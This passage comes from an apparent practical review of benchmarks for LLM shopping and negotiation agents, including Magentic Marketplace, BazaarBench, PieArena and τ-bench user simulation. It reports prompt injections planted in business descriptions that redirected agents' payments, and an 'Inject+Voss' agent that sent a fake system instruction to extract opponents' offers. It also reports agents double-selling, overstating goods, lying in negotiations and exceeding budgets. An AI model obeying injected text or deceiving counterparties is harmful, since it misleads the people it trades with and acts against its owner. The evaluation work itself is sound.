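With perfect search, the best models came close to the optimum. Bansal and colleagues name these as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the paper, and as Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 in their summary for Microsoft's website. Only GPT-4.1 is on both lists, but several models from 2025 could evidently choose well from three good candidates.

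They did worse when they had to pick those candidates out of a longer list. In the medium restaurant market, going from 3 search results to 100 lowered consumer welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figure may not apply at higher settings. The website summary gives approximate welfare totals, with an optimum of about 2,200:

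| Model | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(For GPT-5 with 100 results, the summary's text gives 1,400 and its chart about 1,100. The chart agrees with the 44% in the paper.)

GPT-4o ranked last when given 3 results and second when given 100. A claim that one of these models shops better than another therefore needs to state how many results they were given.

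Bansal and colleagues call the decline a paradox of choice, after the idea that people choose worse when they have more options. But the design of their market suggests that irrelevant results caused it. The market has three restaurants for each customer, and the software ensures that no customer's order is contained in another's, so hardly any restaurant outside a customer's own three can fill the order, and nearly all the extra results are useless. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't offer what the customer wanted. A search for printer toner, by contrast, would return dozens of suitable products, and a longer list might help the agent find a lower price. The experiment gives good evidence that irrelevant results hurt these models in this market, but little evidence about whether a wider choice of suitable products would.

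Bansal and colleagues also suspect that their own design contributed to the fall in welfare. More conversations give the model more text to read and make an early proposal more likely to come from an unsuitable business, which matters if the agent tends to accept early proposals. Contacting more businesses did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent more than a hundred messages per customer when it had 100 results, and its welfare still fell.

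### How the scoring formula sets the size of a fall

The percentages also depend on α, which the tester chooses. Suppose that every customer buys at the average price m and that a share f of the purchases fit. The average value received is α × m × f, and everyone pays m, so

```
mean utility = α × m × f − m = m × (α × f − 1)
```

Now let the share of fitting purchases drop from 90% to 70%. The same mistakes produce very different headlines:

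| α | Mean utility at f = 0.9 | Mean utility at f = 0.7 | Fall in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.35m | 0.05m | 86% |
| 2 (Magentic Marketplace) | 0.80m | 0.40m | 50% |
| 4 | 2.60m | 1.80m | 31% |

Bansal and colleagues set α to 2 so that a purchase at the average price gives the customer as much utility as it gives the restaurant revenue. This value is a convention rather than a measurement of what a meal is worth to customers. If Claude Sonnet 4's losses came only from unsuitable purchases at the average price, and 90% of its purchases were suitable at first, a 65.4% fall in customer utility would mean that 64% were suitable with 100 results. With α set to 4, the same purchases would have produced a 40% fall.

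The choice of α can reverse a ranking. One agent might pay the average price and get 90% of orders right, while another pays 25% less and gets 80% right. At α = 2, the cheaper agent leads by 0.85m to 0.80m. At α = 4, the more accurate one leads by 2.60m to 2.45m. Our company should therefore ask for the share of correct orders and the average price paid, and use its own estimate of what a wrong order costs. The company could return the wrong toner and lose some postage and staff time, whereas the formula treats the whole price as lost.

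Consumer welfare also leaves out the sellers, and high prices can reduce the total gains from trade as well as move money from buyers to sellers. This happened in one of the simulated markets in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), where agents set prices for products that differed from one another. In some set-ups, the loss was 15% of the welfare that ordinary competition would have produced, more than the 13.7% that a joint monopoly would have caused. Magentic Marketplace gives businesses prices but no costs, so a tester cannot calculate total welfare from its results.

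### The first offer usually wins

The best-known result from Magentic Marketplace is that agents tend to accept the first proposal they get. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the first proposal. In the restaurant market, GPT-4o chose the first of three proposals 100% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference of all, when choosing contractors. It picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

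All of these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, so each is probably based on about 15 purchases. The example in Microsoft's *Getting Started* guide to the software uses a dataset called "mexican_3_9", apparently 3 customers and 9 businesses, and three customers over five runs would make 15 purchases. If so, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal 14 times out of 15, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 99%. GPT-4.1 took it 9 times out of 15, with an interval of 36 to 80%, which only just excludes the one third expected by chance. The preference is real for most of the models, but 15 purchases are too few to establish a multiple like 30.

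Bansal and colleagues found that the leading models chose almost evenly among the first, second and third businesses in a list of search results. This seems to contradict ACES, the mock store in which the top row got most of the purchases, but the sample was also small. With 15 choices, an observed share of one third is compatible with a true share from about 15 to 58%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate position bias.

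The size of the first-proposal result is clearer than its meaning for customers. The paper describes it as an advantage of "response speed over quality", but the test of list positions used three identical businesses, and the test of proposals apparently did too. Taking the first offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it does when a better one is on its way. The scaffold may also contribute to the preference for first offers, because agents have to fetch their messages, and one that checks early may see a single offer and have no reason to expect another.

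A tester could separate these explanations by holding back the proposals until all are ready, then delivering them together in random order. If the preference disappears, the cause was timing, and a marketplace could fix it by collecting offers for a minute. If the first offer in the message still wins, the tester can make the others gradually cheaper until the agent switches, which shows how much the preference costs in dollars.

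Anchoring on the first offer also appears in a different kind of market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents traded by posting prices, and the opening offer influenced what later agents asked or bid. The pattern varied between models and partly reversed for one. This result concerns the price agents settle on rather than which seller they choose, so it supports general caution about opening offers but doesn't replicate Microsoft's finding.

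Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions: invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors and planted instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but planted instructions often redirected every payment from GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to the manipulative business. These cases show that the failure can happen, but they don't establish how often it would happen in real markets, where attackers would keep rewriting their text until something worked.

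No one seems to have published a rerun of these experiments on models from 2026, so the falls and the first-proposal bias may not describe current agents. *Toolflation* (2026) puts recent models on both sides of a market. Coding agents running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol buy software tools from sellers played by five models. The paper examines how sellers' descriptions distort the market, but it does not test the effect of answering first.

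### A second-hand market that runs for a month

Magentic Marketplace is a static market, where nobody learns from earlier deals. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which earlier deals can affect later ones. It resembles Craigslist or Facebook Marketplace. Its 100 agents each own a few items, look for more to buy, negotiate, arrange a meeting or shipment, and rate one another. Vending-Bench follows one agent running a business, and Project Deal had agents trade people's real goods. BazaarBench has many agents and no real goods, so its software can record every item's owner and condition.

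The inventories come from 20,367 eBay listings priced between $1 and $5,000. One agent, for example, starts with several Apple phones, including an iPhone 8 that cost it $71 and that it offers for $202.50. It also wants to buy another phone for at most $323. The ordinary instructions tell agents to pursue their owner's interests, list only what they own and describe it truthfully. Agents act in steps of two simulated hours and have 31 possible actions.

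Wang and colleagues first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, one with GPT-5.5 playing all 100 agents, one with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one with GPT-5.4-mini. They then made copies of each market as it stood on day 30. In each copy, the model under test took over the same 20 agents, with their belongings and histories, while the original model kept the other 80. The copy ran for seven more days under ordinary instructions, deadline pressure or instructions to exploit other traders. Testing five models under each kind of instruction in all three markets produced 45 continuations. Because every model tested in a given market starts from the same situation, differences in goods and past deals can't explain differences between their results.

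The scoring covers six types of failure and follows each through five stages. Take a phone in "good" condition. The seller's recorded reasoning considers calling it "like new" (considered), the seller tries to post that listing (attempted), the platform publishes it (reached another participant), a buyer makes an offer (acted upon), and the sale goes through (carried through). These are the totals for the five tested models under ordinary instructions:

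| Failure | Attempted | Carried through |
|---|---|---|
| Overstating an item's condition | 9 | 2 |
| Listing an item the seller doesn't have | 34 | 7 |
| Promising one item to several buyers | 71 | 58 |
| Confirming a deal too early | 188 | 88 |
| Exposing personal information or moving off the platform | 1,011 | 269 |
| Making false claims about reputation | 26 | 0 |

Of the 269 privacy failures that agents carried through, 238 were photos sent without selecting a privacy option. The photos were text descriptions, and the option did not change them. Skipping a setting that has no effect is weaker evidence that an agent disregards privacy than giving out a phone number.

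### Who should keep track of the last tablet?

All five models promised the same item to several buyers without any pressure to cheat, which makes this the most informative failure in the table. In one case, a seller with a single Samsung tablet promised it to a buyer for $27 and then offered it to a second buyer as a backup. The seller noted "a potential double sale situation" in its recorded reasoning but confirmed both deals anyway.

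BazaarBench makes this mistake easy because it doesn't reserve an item when a buyer and seller agree, so the seller can keep accepting offers for it. An ordinary online shop would reduce its stock count and block the second sale. One could therefore argue that Wang and colleagues left out a basic safeguard and blamed the agents for the resulting errors.

The software had no field marking an item as promised or sold, but it showed sellers their accepted deals and planned meetings, so the agents had the information they needed. People who sell through classified ads often arrange deals by message, and they also have to remember their own promises. GPT-5.4-mini relisted a charger it had already sold, accepted offers from three buyers and then made counteroffers to three more. Keeping track of such promises is part of the job for an agent that sells surplus laptops on a classifieds site, but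 it matters much less for one that sells through a system with stock control.

This choice could account for most of the failed deals. Under ordinary instructions, the tested sellers made 916 deals, and 141 of them (15.4%) went through on the platform although the item was missing or in worse condition than promised. In 126 of those 141, the seller had already used the same item in another completed deal. If a reservation system had stopped all 126, only 15 would remain, or 1.6% of the 916 deals. This calculation assumes that agents would behave the same way on a platform with reservations and that the system would track items rather than listings, which it would have to do to catch the charger. Wang and colleagues released the simulator and the saved markets, so anyone can test this. Until someone does, BazaarBench supports the claim that current agents can double-sell, but it doesn't establish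 how much a reservation rule would help.

### Deadlines and instructions to cheat

In the test of deadline pressure, agents had to complete at least three sales in five days and two purchases in three days, but their instructions did not ask them to break any rule. Attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107, and every model made more of them. This was partly because agents traded more, but attempts also rose from 7.8 to 9.9 per hundred deals in which a tested agent was the seller. The share of deals completed with missing or overstated goods was 13.8% with the deadline and 15.4% without it.

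Instructions to exploit other traders had a much larger effect on that share, which went from 15.4% to 33.4%. The models differed widely:

| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |

GPT-5.4 contributes a good deal to the overall rise. Without it, the share rises from 15.8% to 24.4%. The missing reservations don't explain the rise. If we exclude every deal in which the seller had already used the item elsewhere, the share still rises from 1.6% to 17.5%, because the additional failures mostly involve overstated conditions and goods that never existed.

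Under hostile instructions, the table's gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is far too wide to result from chance in a few deals, so at least those two models can be compared. The table can't be used to rank models under ordinary instructions, because the percentages are close and each combination of market, model and instructions ran only once. When Wang and colleagues repeated individual decisions with identical inputs, 4 to 8% of the actions changed, and such changes can add up to a different market outcome over a week of trading.

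Agents also appeared to earn more by cheating. Average simulated earnings for the week were $20 per agent under ordinary instructions and $33 under instructions to exploit others, mostly because agents sold items they never had. But the simulated buyers had little chance of catching a cheat. Inspecting an item at a meeting returned only the quality value stored with the listing, so a buyer could "inspect" a vacuum cleaner that did not exist and then confirm the purchase.

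Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results assuming that an inspection reveals the problem and the buyer then walks away. Earnings became $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under hostile ones, a difference of 53 cents with a 95% interval from −$7.59 to $8.34. The finding that dishonest agents earn more thus depends on buyers who can't see what they are buying. But the recalculation changes the score afterwards and doesn't let sellers adapt to more alert buyers. Such a study also needs to check separately whether the simulated sellers respond to profit.

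Wang and colleagues describe their percentages as measurements of these simulated markets, not estimates of fraud or failure on a live platform. Their method of copying a saved market and changing only the agent or its instructions is more useful to our company. Testing one more model takes nine continuations. At list prices, the language model that judged messages and reasoning would have cost about $6,500 for the study's 48 runs, in addition to the cost of the agents. To test whether its purchasing agent can handle sellers who promise the same stock twice, a company could start with a much smaller market built from its own orders, provided the software records who has the stock.

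## Testing agents that bargain

An agent in BazaarBench has to find goods, arrange meetings and keep track of its stock as well as haggle. If it overpays for a tablet, the tester can't easily tell whether it bargained badly or picked a greedy seller. A negotiation arena includes only the bargaining.

### How an arena works

Suppose our company wants a used label printer and a dealer's agent is selling one. The tester tells the buyer's agent to pay at most $100 and the seller's agent to take at least $60, and tells neither the other's limit. The agents take turns making offers until one accepts, one walks away or they run out of turns. Without a deal, each side is left with its outside option, the best it can do elsewhere. A sensible limit depends on that option. If another dealer sells the same printer for $100, the company shouldn't pay more than $100 here, even if the printer is worth $150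 to it.

The two sides divide the $40 between their limits, and the seller's share of this surplus is

```
seller's share = (price − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)
```

At a price of $85, the seller gets (85 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 62.5% of the surplus and the buyer keeps 37.5%.

A tester should also include cases where the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, so the right result is no deal. Without such cases, an agent that agrees to everything has a perfect agreement rate. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a case like this to screen models before ranking them. This and several other checks reduced the number of models from 326 to 13.

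### Why the measures disagree

Imagine three selling agents that each bargain over the printer many times:

| Agent | Deals reached | Average price | Seller's share in those deals | Seller's gain per negotiation | Both sides' gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | $70 | 25% | $10 | $40 |
| B | 60% | $90 | 75% | $18 | $24 |
| C | 80% | $85 | 62.5% | $20 | $32 |

Agent A reaches the most deals and creates the most total gain, B gets the largest share of the gain, and C earns the most for its owner. Measuring by share favours B because it leaves out failed negotiations.

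If the agents bargain over more than the price, the total gain can also differ between successful deals. Suppose delivery by Friday is worth $30 to the buyer and costs the seller $5. Adding it to the deal creates another $25 to divide, and two agents that argue only about the price will miss that gain. PieArena therefore reports the total gain as a percentage of the most the two sides could have achieved together.

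NegotiationArena, an early platform, showed how much the choice of measure matters. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had four models play 60 games for every pairing and order of play. In one game, the seller's cost was 40, the buyer's limit was 60, and the agents had ten turns. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average and leaving the sellers 5% of the surplus.

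In another game, the agents swapped resources. GPT-4 won 76% of the decided games against Claude 2.1 when GPT-4 moved second, but Claude 2.1 won 72% when the order was reversed. A test with a fixed order would therefore have favoured the second mover. When moving second, GPT-4 won more often than Claude 2.1 did but gained less on average (1.38 units against 2.45).

Bianchi and colleagues also told GPT-4 to be cunning and insult its opponent while the two divided $100. GPT-4 got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average share hardly changed, at about $49, because some games ended without a deal. The win rate excluded those games. The models are long out of date, but a win rate that a vendor advertises today could hide the same problem.

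### Overspending and overpaying

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) tested agents on consumer purchases, from electronics to cars and houses. In its arena, A2A-NT, the buyer and seller agents both see the retail price, but only the seller sees the wholesale cost. GPT-4o estimated the wholesale costs because real ones are rarely public. Nine models played both roles against each other and themselves, negotiating over 50 products for up to 30 rounds at a time. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

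The prompt told buyers never to exceed the budget and sellers never to go below cost. Here is how often some of the models did so anyway, as a percentage of all negotiations:

| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

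No model overspent when its budget was at or above the retail price, as it was in two fifths of the negotiations. The table's rates include those negotiations, so they understate the risk for a buyer with a tighter budget. In the other three fifths, the overspending rate works out to about 4.6% for o3 and 19.6% for Qwen2.5-7B.

As a buyer, o3 got the largest discounts, but it exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. Zhu, Sun and colleagues did find that better bargainers tended to have fewer problems overall (a correlation of −0.67), but that comparison covered only six models, so a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

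The arena counts a violation as soon as the buyer agrees to the price in words. A payment card with a $200 cap would stop our company's agent from paying more, but the agent might still promise a seller money that the company won't pay.

When the budget was above the retail price, some buyers paid more than retail, often after they had revealed their budget and the seller had raised its offer to match. Discounts were also nearly nine percentage points larger at the lowest budgets than at the highest. Part of this gap may exist because a buyer that obeys a low limit can't complete deals above it. Still, an agent that treats a spending limit as a target price could waste a lot of money without breaking a rule. Our company can check for this by giving its agent the same order with limits of $150, $200 and $300, all above the normal price, and comparing what it pays.

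The study also gives its headline loss for sellers as a share of revenue, which can hide a much larger fall in profit. DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 6.1% when it bought from a copy of itself and 17.4% when it bought from GPT-3.5, and the paper concludes that the weaker seller "earns 14.13% less". The Toyota Camry in the dataset costs the seller 80% of its retail price. At that cost, these discounts would cut the profit on each $100 of retail price from $13.89 to $2.65, a fall of 81%. A weak buyer facing a DeepSeek-R1 seller paid only 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, so the choice of model mattered much more for sellers in these negotiations.

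### The same model with 197 different prompts

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition run by researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and only the prompts differed, whereas comparisons between models usually keep the instructions the same. The prompts came from 278 people in more than 40 countries, whose negotiating experience ranged from none to extensive. In the final round, each of 197 agents met every opponent in both roles to negotiate the price of a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. The competition produced 180,098 negotiations, including those from an earlier practice round.

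In the chair negotiation, the agents' agreement rates ranged from 40% to 86%. Their average gain over the outside option, counting failed negotiations as zero, ranged from $9.80 to $49.13, a fivefold difference due to the prompt alone. A test should use the instructions that the agent will receive in practice, because a vendor may demonstrate an agent with a prompt that an expert has refined for weeks, while an employee may type two sentences.

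Agents with warm prompts did better on average than those with cold ones. They earned fewer points per deal in the contract negotiations but more than made up for it by reaching more deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which followed instructions to be ruthless and did poorly because its opponents kept walking away. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", did well by building rapport while trying to extract as much value as possible.

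This result doesn't establish that warmth helps in general. People wrote their own prompts, and those who wrote warm ones may also have written better prompts in other ways. The result also depends on how much an agent loses by failing to agree. An agent without a contract got 500 points out of a possible 3,500, so most failures meant a large loss. If agents got more points without a contract, tough ones would lose less when the other side walked away.

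"Inject+Voss", one of the best agents at claiming value, cheated by sending its opponents what looked like a system instruction to list their offers from opening to final. It assured them that the answers "will not be visible to me". Its rank depends heavily on how easily GPT-4o-mini was fooled in 2025, so it is little guide to how the agent would do against a model that ignores such messages.

### Opponents and scaffolds

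Self-play, where an agent bargains with a copy of itself, can measure agreement and total gain but not bargaining strength. The two copies' shares always add up to 100%, so their average is always 50%. Comparing agents' shares requires different opponents, and the ranking can depend on the mix of opponents. Suppose agent X gets 70% of the surplus from weak opponents and 45% from strong ones, while Y gets 60% and 52%. If four in five opponents are weak, X leads by 65% to 58.4%. If four in five are strong, Y leads by 53.6% to 50%.

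PieArena estimates a skill for each agent from all its games against other models. The expected share depends on the difference in skill, with corrections for who speaks first and for any advantage built into a role:

```
expected share of i against j = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))
x = skill of i − skill of j + first-speaker effect + role effect
```

If the other effects are zero, a skill difference of 0.4 gives the better agent about 60% of the surplus. The formula corrects for the advantage of moving first or second, which distorted the simple win rates in NegotiationArena. But it gives each agent a single skill score, so it cannot represent a case like X and Y, where each does better against a different kind of opponent. Our company should look at the results against agents like those its suppliers use, if it can find out which agents those are.

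The scaffold can also change the ranking. Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested each model with and without a scaffold that kept notes on the other side's preferences and planned each round. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 negotiating a job offer achieved 80.0% of the possible total gain without the scaffold and 90.3% with it. GPT-5, which had little room to improve, rose only from 96.0% to 97.0%. The scaffold moved ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth to seventh in the ranking for negotiations with several issues. A company that plans to build its own scaffold could therefore choose the wrong model if it relies on a ranking made without one.

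### Game theory or people as the yardstick

A ranking shows which agent bargains best, but even that agent might bargain poorly. Game theory offers a standard that doesn't depend on the other agents. Suppose the seller of the $60-to-$100 printer makes the last offer, and both sides know both limits, care only about money and lose nothing by waiting. The buyer does better by accepting $99 than by leaving with nothing, so the seller can refuse every earlier offer and take 97.5% of the surplus. If the buyer makes the last offer, the price is $61 and the seller gets 2.5%. By this standard, $85 is a poor result for the seller when the seller makes the last offer and an excellent one when the buyer does.

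Once the limits are hidden, the solution also depends on what each side believes about the other's limit, so the tester has to specify those beliefs before scoring anyone. In practice, as *Agentic markets* points out, LLM agents don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies, and their performance depends strongly on prompts and the set-up. In the grocery negotiations of Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the better-informed side even did worse. Against opponents like these, the equilibrium strategy may not earn the most. An agent's distance from the equilibrium is therefore useful for spotting odd behaviour, but it is a poor measure of how much money the agent will make.

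Human results are easier to interpret, provided the people are a sensible comparison. In PieArena, 23 pairs of business students achieved 87.4% of the possible total gain in the job negotiation, with a 95% interval of roughly 84 to 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 on its own did significantly worse than the students, but with the scaffold it was statistically indistinguishable from them. GPT-5 beat the students with or without the scaffold. The students had just taken a negotiation course, so an agent that does worse than them might still do better than an employee who orders office supplies alongside other work.

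### Limits that leak

Arenas usually give the buyer's agent a secret budget, but people who send an agent shopping often describe themselves instead. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether such a description reveals how much the shopper would pay. In half of their 720 conversations about headphones, the buyer's agent had a confidential budget of between $50 and $500. In the other half, it had a description of the shopper with no dollar amount, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile with an expensive home system. Another agent then read each conversation and estimated the buyer's maximum. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role.

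When the true budget was $100 higher, the estimate rose by only $21 on average. With descriptions, it rose by $100 for every $100 increase in the maximum the researchers assigned to the shopper. They attribute this to what they call role coherence, meaning that an agent acting for a particular kind of person asks questions and reacts to prices as that person would. When they deleted occupations, hobbies and other personal details from the conversations, the estimate still rose by $93 per $100.

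However, only the agents with a number were told to keep it secret, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from that instruction. Testing a description with a request for discretion would help to separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of having a number. The assigned maximums are also the researchers' guesses. Three descriptions they wrote for a $300 shopper produced average estimates of $290, $386 and $480. The seller never used the estimates to raise its prices, so the study shows that information leaks but doesn't measure how much more shoppers would pay as a result.

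The finding means that using a secret number in an arena may make the buyer's position look safer than it would be in ordinary use. A tester can run the same negotiations with a secret number and again with a realistic description, let the seller set its own prices, and compare what the buyer pays.

### How close newer arenas come to real bargaining

Arenas are useful because testers can score them exactly, having assigned the limits themselves, and can repeat them cheaply. At the prices and token counts that Vaccaro and colleagues list, a thousand chair negotiations cost about 90 cents with GPT-4o-mini and $13 with GPT-4o. (Their totals are lower because they leave out the cost of input text.) In their tests, the top of the rankings settled after about 200 negotiations per agent, but a test of closely matched models may need more. PieArena has 144 negotiations per model in each scenario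 that it uses for ranking.

The main objection to these tests is that real bargainers often don't know their own limits, have a reputation to protect and can take their business elsewhere. Newer designs have dealt best with the ability to go elsewhere. In the MIT competition, every agent was told what it would get without a deal, and both PieArena and A2A-NT include negotiations that an agent ought to abandon. These outside options are fixed, though, while a real buyer can ask other dealers for quotes during a negotiation. That is easier to test in a simulated marketplace with several sellers.

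Reputation is harder to include, because an agent in a one-off negotiation can lie without losing future business. In PieArena, a language model judge estimated the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while xAI's models stayed in the single digits or low double digits. An agent's share of the surplus doesn't show whether it won that share honestly. The MIT competition penalised unpleasant behaviour by asking the opposing agent to rate each negotiation, and Inject+Voss ranked in the bottom 12% on this measure. Such ratings agree only moderately with human ones. When a model rated 228 negotiations from the human participants' point of view, the correlation with their own ratings was 0.58.

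A rating after a single deal also doesn't show how two agents would bargain if they had to deal with each other again. BazaarBench comes closer, because its agents rate one another and can deal repeatedly over 30 days, but its failure measures cover stock, honesty and privacy rather than each side's share of the surplus. To test whether hard bargaining benefits an agent in the long run, a tester could have the same two agents negotiate ten orders in a row, keep their memory between orders and let either one switch partners.

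Uncertain limits are the hardest gap to close because they are difficult to score exactly. The descriptions in the headphone experiment are closer to how people delegate than a secret number is, but the tester then has to guess what the shopper would have paid. Our company can avoid much of this problem for routine purchases such as toner by using its current supplier's price as the buyer's maximum.

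## Checking whether simulated customers behave like people

Tests in which a language model plays the customer, including those that replace a secret budget with a description of a shopper, rely on the model to act like the customer it plays. The best evidence on how well this works comes from τ-bench, because two research teams have rerun its tasks with people playing the customer.

### The customer as part of the measuring instrument

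In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues give the simulated user, a language model, an instruction that the agent can't see. In one retail task, the model plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchanges, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has the shop's written policy and tools for looking up and changing orders. The two exchange messages until the user model sends a stop signal. The agent passes if the only change to the shop's database is the return of the water bottle and its messages contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

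This check works only if the instruction allows just one outcome, so Yao and colleagues rewrote ambiguous instructions after trial runs. The simulated customer still decides what to reveal and when, and when to end the conversation. If Mei ends it before she confirms the return, the database doesn't change and the agent fails. The score therefore depends on both the agent and the simulated customer.

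*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, measured how often the simulated customer makes mistakes. Annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. The customer made errors in 40% of 50 retail conversations and 47% of 100 airline ones. In 12% of the retail conversations and 13% of the airline ones, the error made the task impossible. If 12% is typical, even a perfect agent would score 88% on the retail tasks. If the errors also occur at random, that agent would have a 36% chance of passing the same task eight times in a row (0.88^8). A low pass^8 may therefore be partly due to the simulated customer's errors.

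In a new set of telecom tasks, the simulated customer's error rate was only 16%, and 6% of conversations had an error that made the task impossible. The customer has a simulated phone and tools that report its actual state, so the model playing the customer has less to remember or invent. Our company could similarly give its simulated employee a stock list to consult.

The choice of user model also affects the agent's success rate. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the simulated customer, the success rate of their GPT-4o agent varied by nine points, from its lowest with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to its highest with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking as the customer, it was 67.8% and 71.3%, respectively. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points, so the nine-point difference is probably real but the smaller ones may be chance.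 Finding out which of these customers is the most realistic requires a comparison with people, because swapping models only shows how the results differ.

### People in the customer's role

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on the 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations.

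A difference of five points looks small, but an average can hide large errors in opposite directions. The researchers therefore grouped the tasks by their simulated success rate and computed a calibration error:

```
calibration error = sum over groups of
    (share of the human conversations in the group)
    × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|
```

The result for US participants was 15.1 points, but the gap was much larger for two groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people, a gap of 21.0 points. The simulation therefore understated the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks and overstated it on the moderately difficult ones.

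### How much of the error comes from the grouping

Part of this pattern would appear even if the simulated users were perfect, because of regression to the mean. The researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs and then compared those same results with people's. If the agent succeeds on a task 30% of the time with any customer, it has a 17% chance (0.7^5) of failing all five runs, which would put the task in the 0% group. The agent will probably do better on that task with people, because the five simulated runs were unlucky.

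A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that simulated users behave exactly like people and that the true success rates of the tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. A task with s successes in five runs then has an expected true rate of (s + 1)/7:

| Simulated result | Expected rate with people | Gap from a perfect simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | 14.3 points |
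| 20% | 28.6% | 8.6 points |
| 40% | 42.9% | 2.9 points |
| 60% | 57.1% | 2.9 points |
| 80% | 71.4% | 8.6 points |
| 100% | 85.7% | 14.3 points |

The average gap is 8.6 points, more than half of the 15.1 that Seshadri and colleagues report. Regression to the mean would account for nearly half of the gap in the 0% group but only 3 of the 21 points in the 60% group. If easy tasks are more common than hard ones, as the 68% success rate on the full set suggests, the expected rate in the 0% group could be about 25%, which would leave little of that group's gap unexplained. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is therefore the more reliable of the two findings, although it comes from only three tasks.

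The same calculation casts doubt on another result. When the researchers told the simulated user to be less polite and ran the 18 tasks five more times, 11 tasks moved to a different group, which they took as a sign that difficulty estimates are sensitive to the prompt. But if the true rates are spread evenly, about 11 of the 18 would change groups in five new runs with the original prompt. A tester can avoid both problems by sorting the tasks with one set of runs and comparing people against a fresh set.

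Regression to the mean can't explain the differences between groups of participants, because all groups did the same tasks and were compared with the same simulated results. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who mostly use Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly use African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% is almost the same as the first group's rate but nearly 11 points above the second's. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the lower figure comes from only 22 participants.

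The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because they recruited by race and dialect together, they can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the two groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

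### A larger study with 31 simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 US residents play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation.

To compare the models with people, they built the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

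```
index = [ communication style + information pattern + clarification
          + reaction to errors + (100 − calibration error)
          + agreement with people's ratings ] / 6
```

The first four scores describe behaviour. Each combines several features that software can count, such as the share of messages with a polite word. For each feature, the similarity between the model's value and the human value is

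```
similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values)
```

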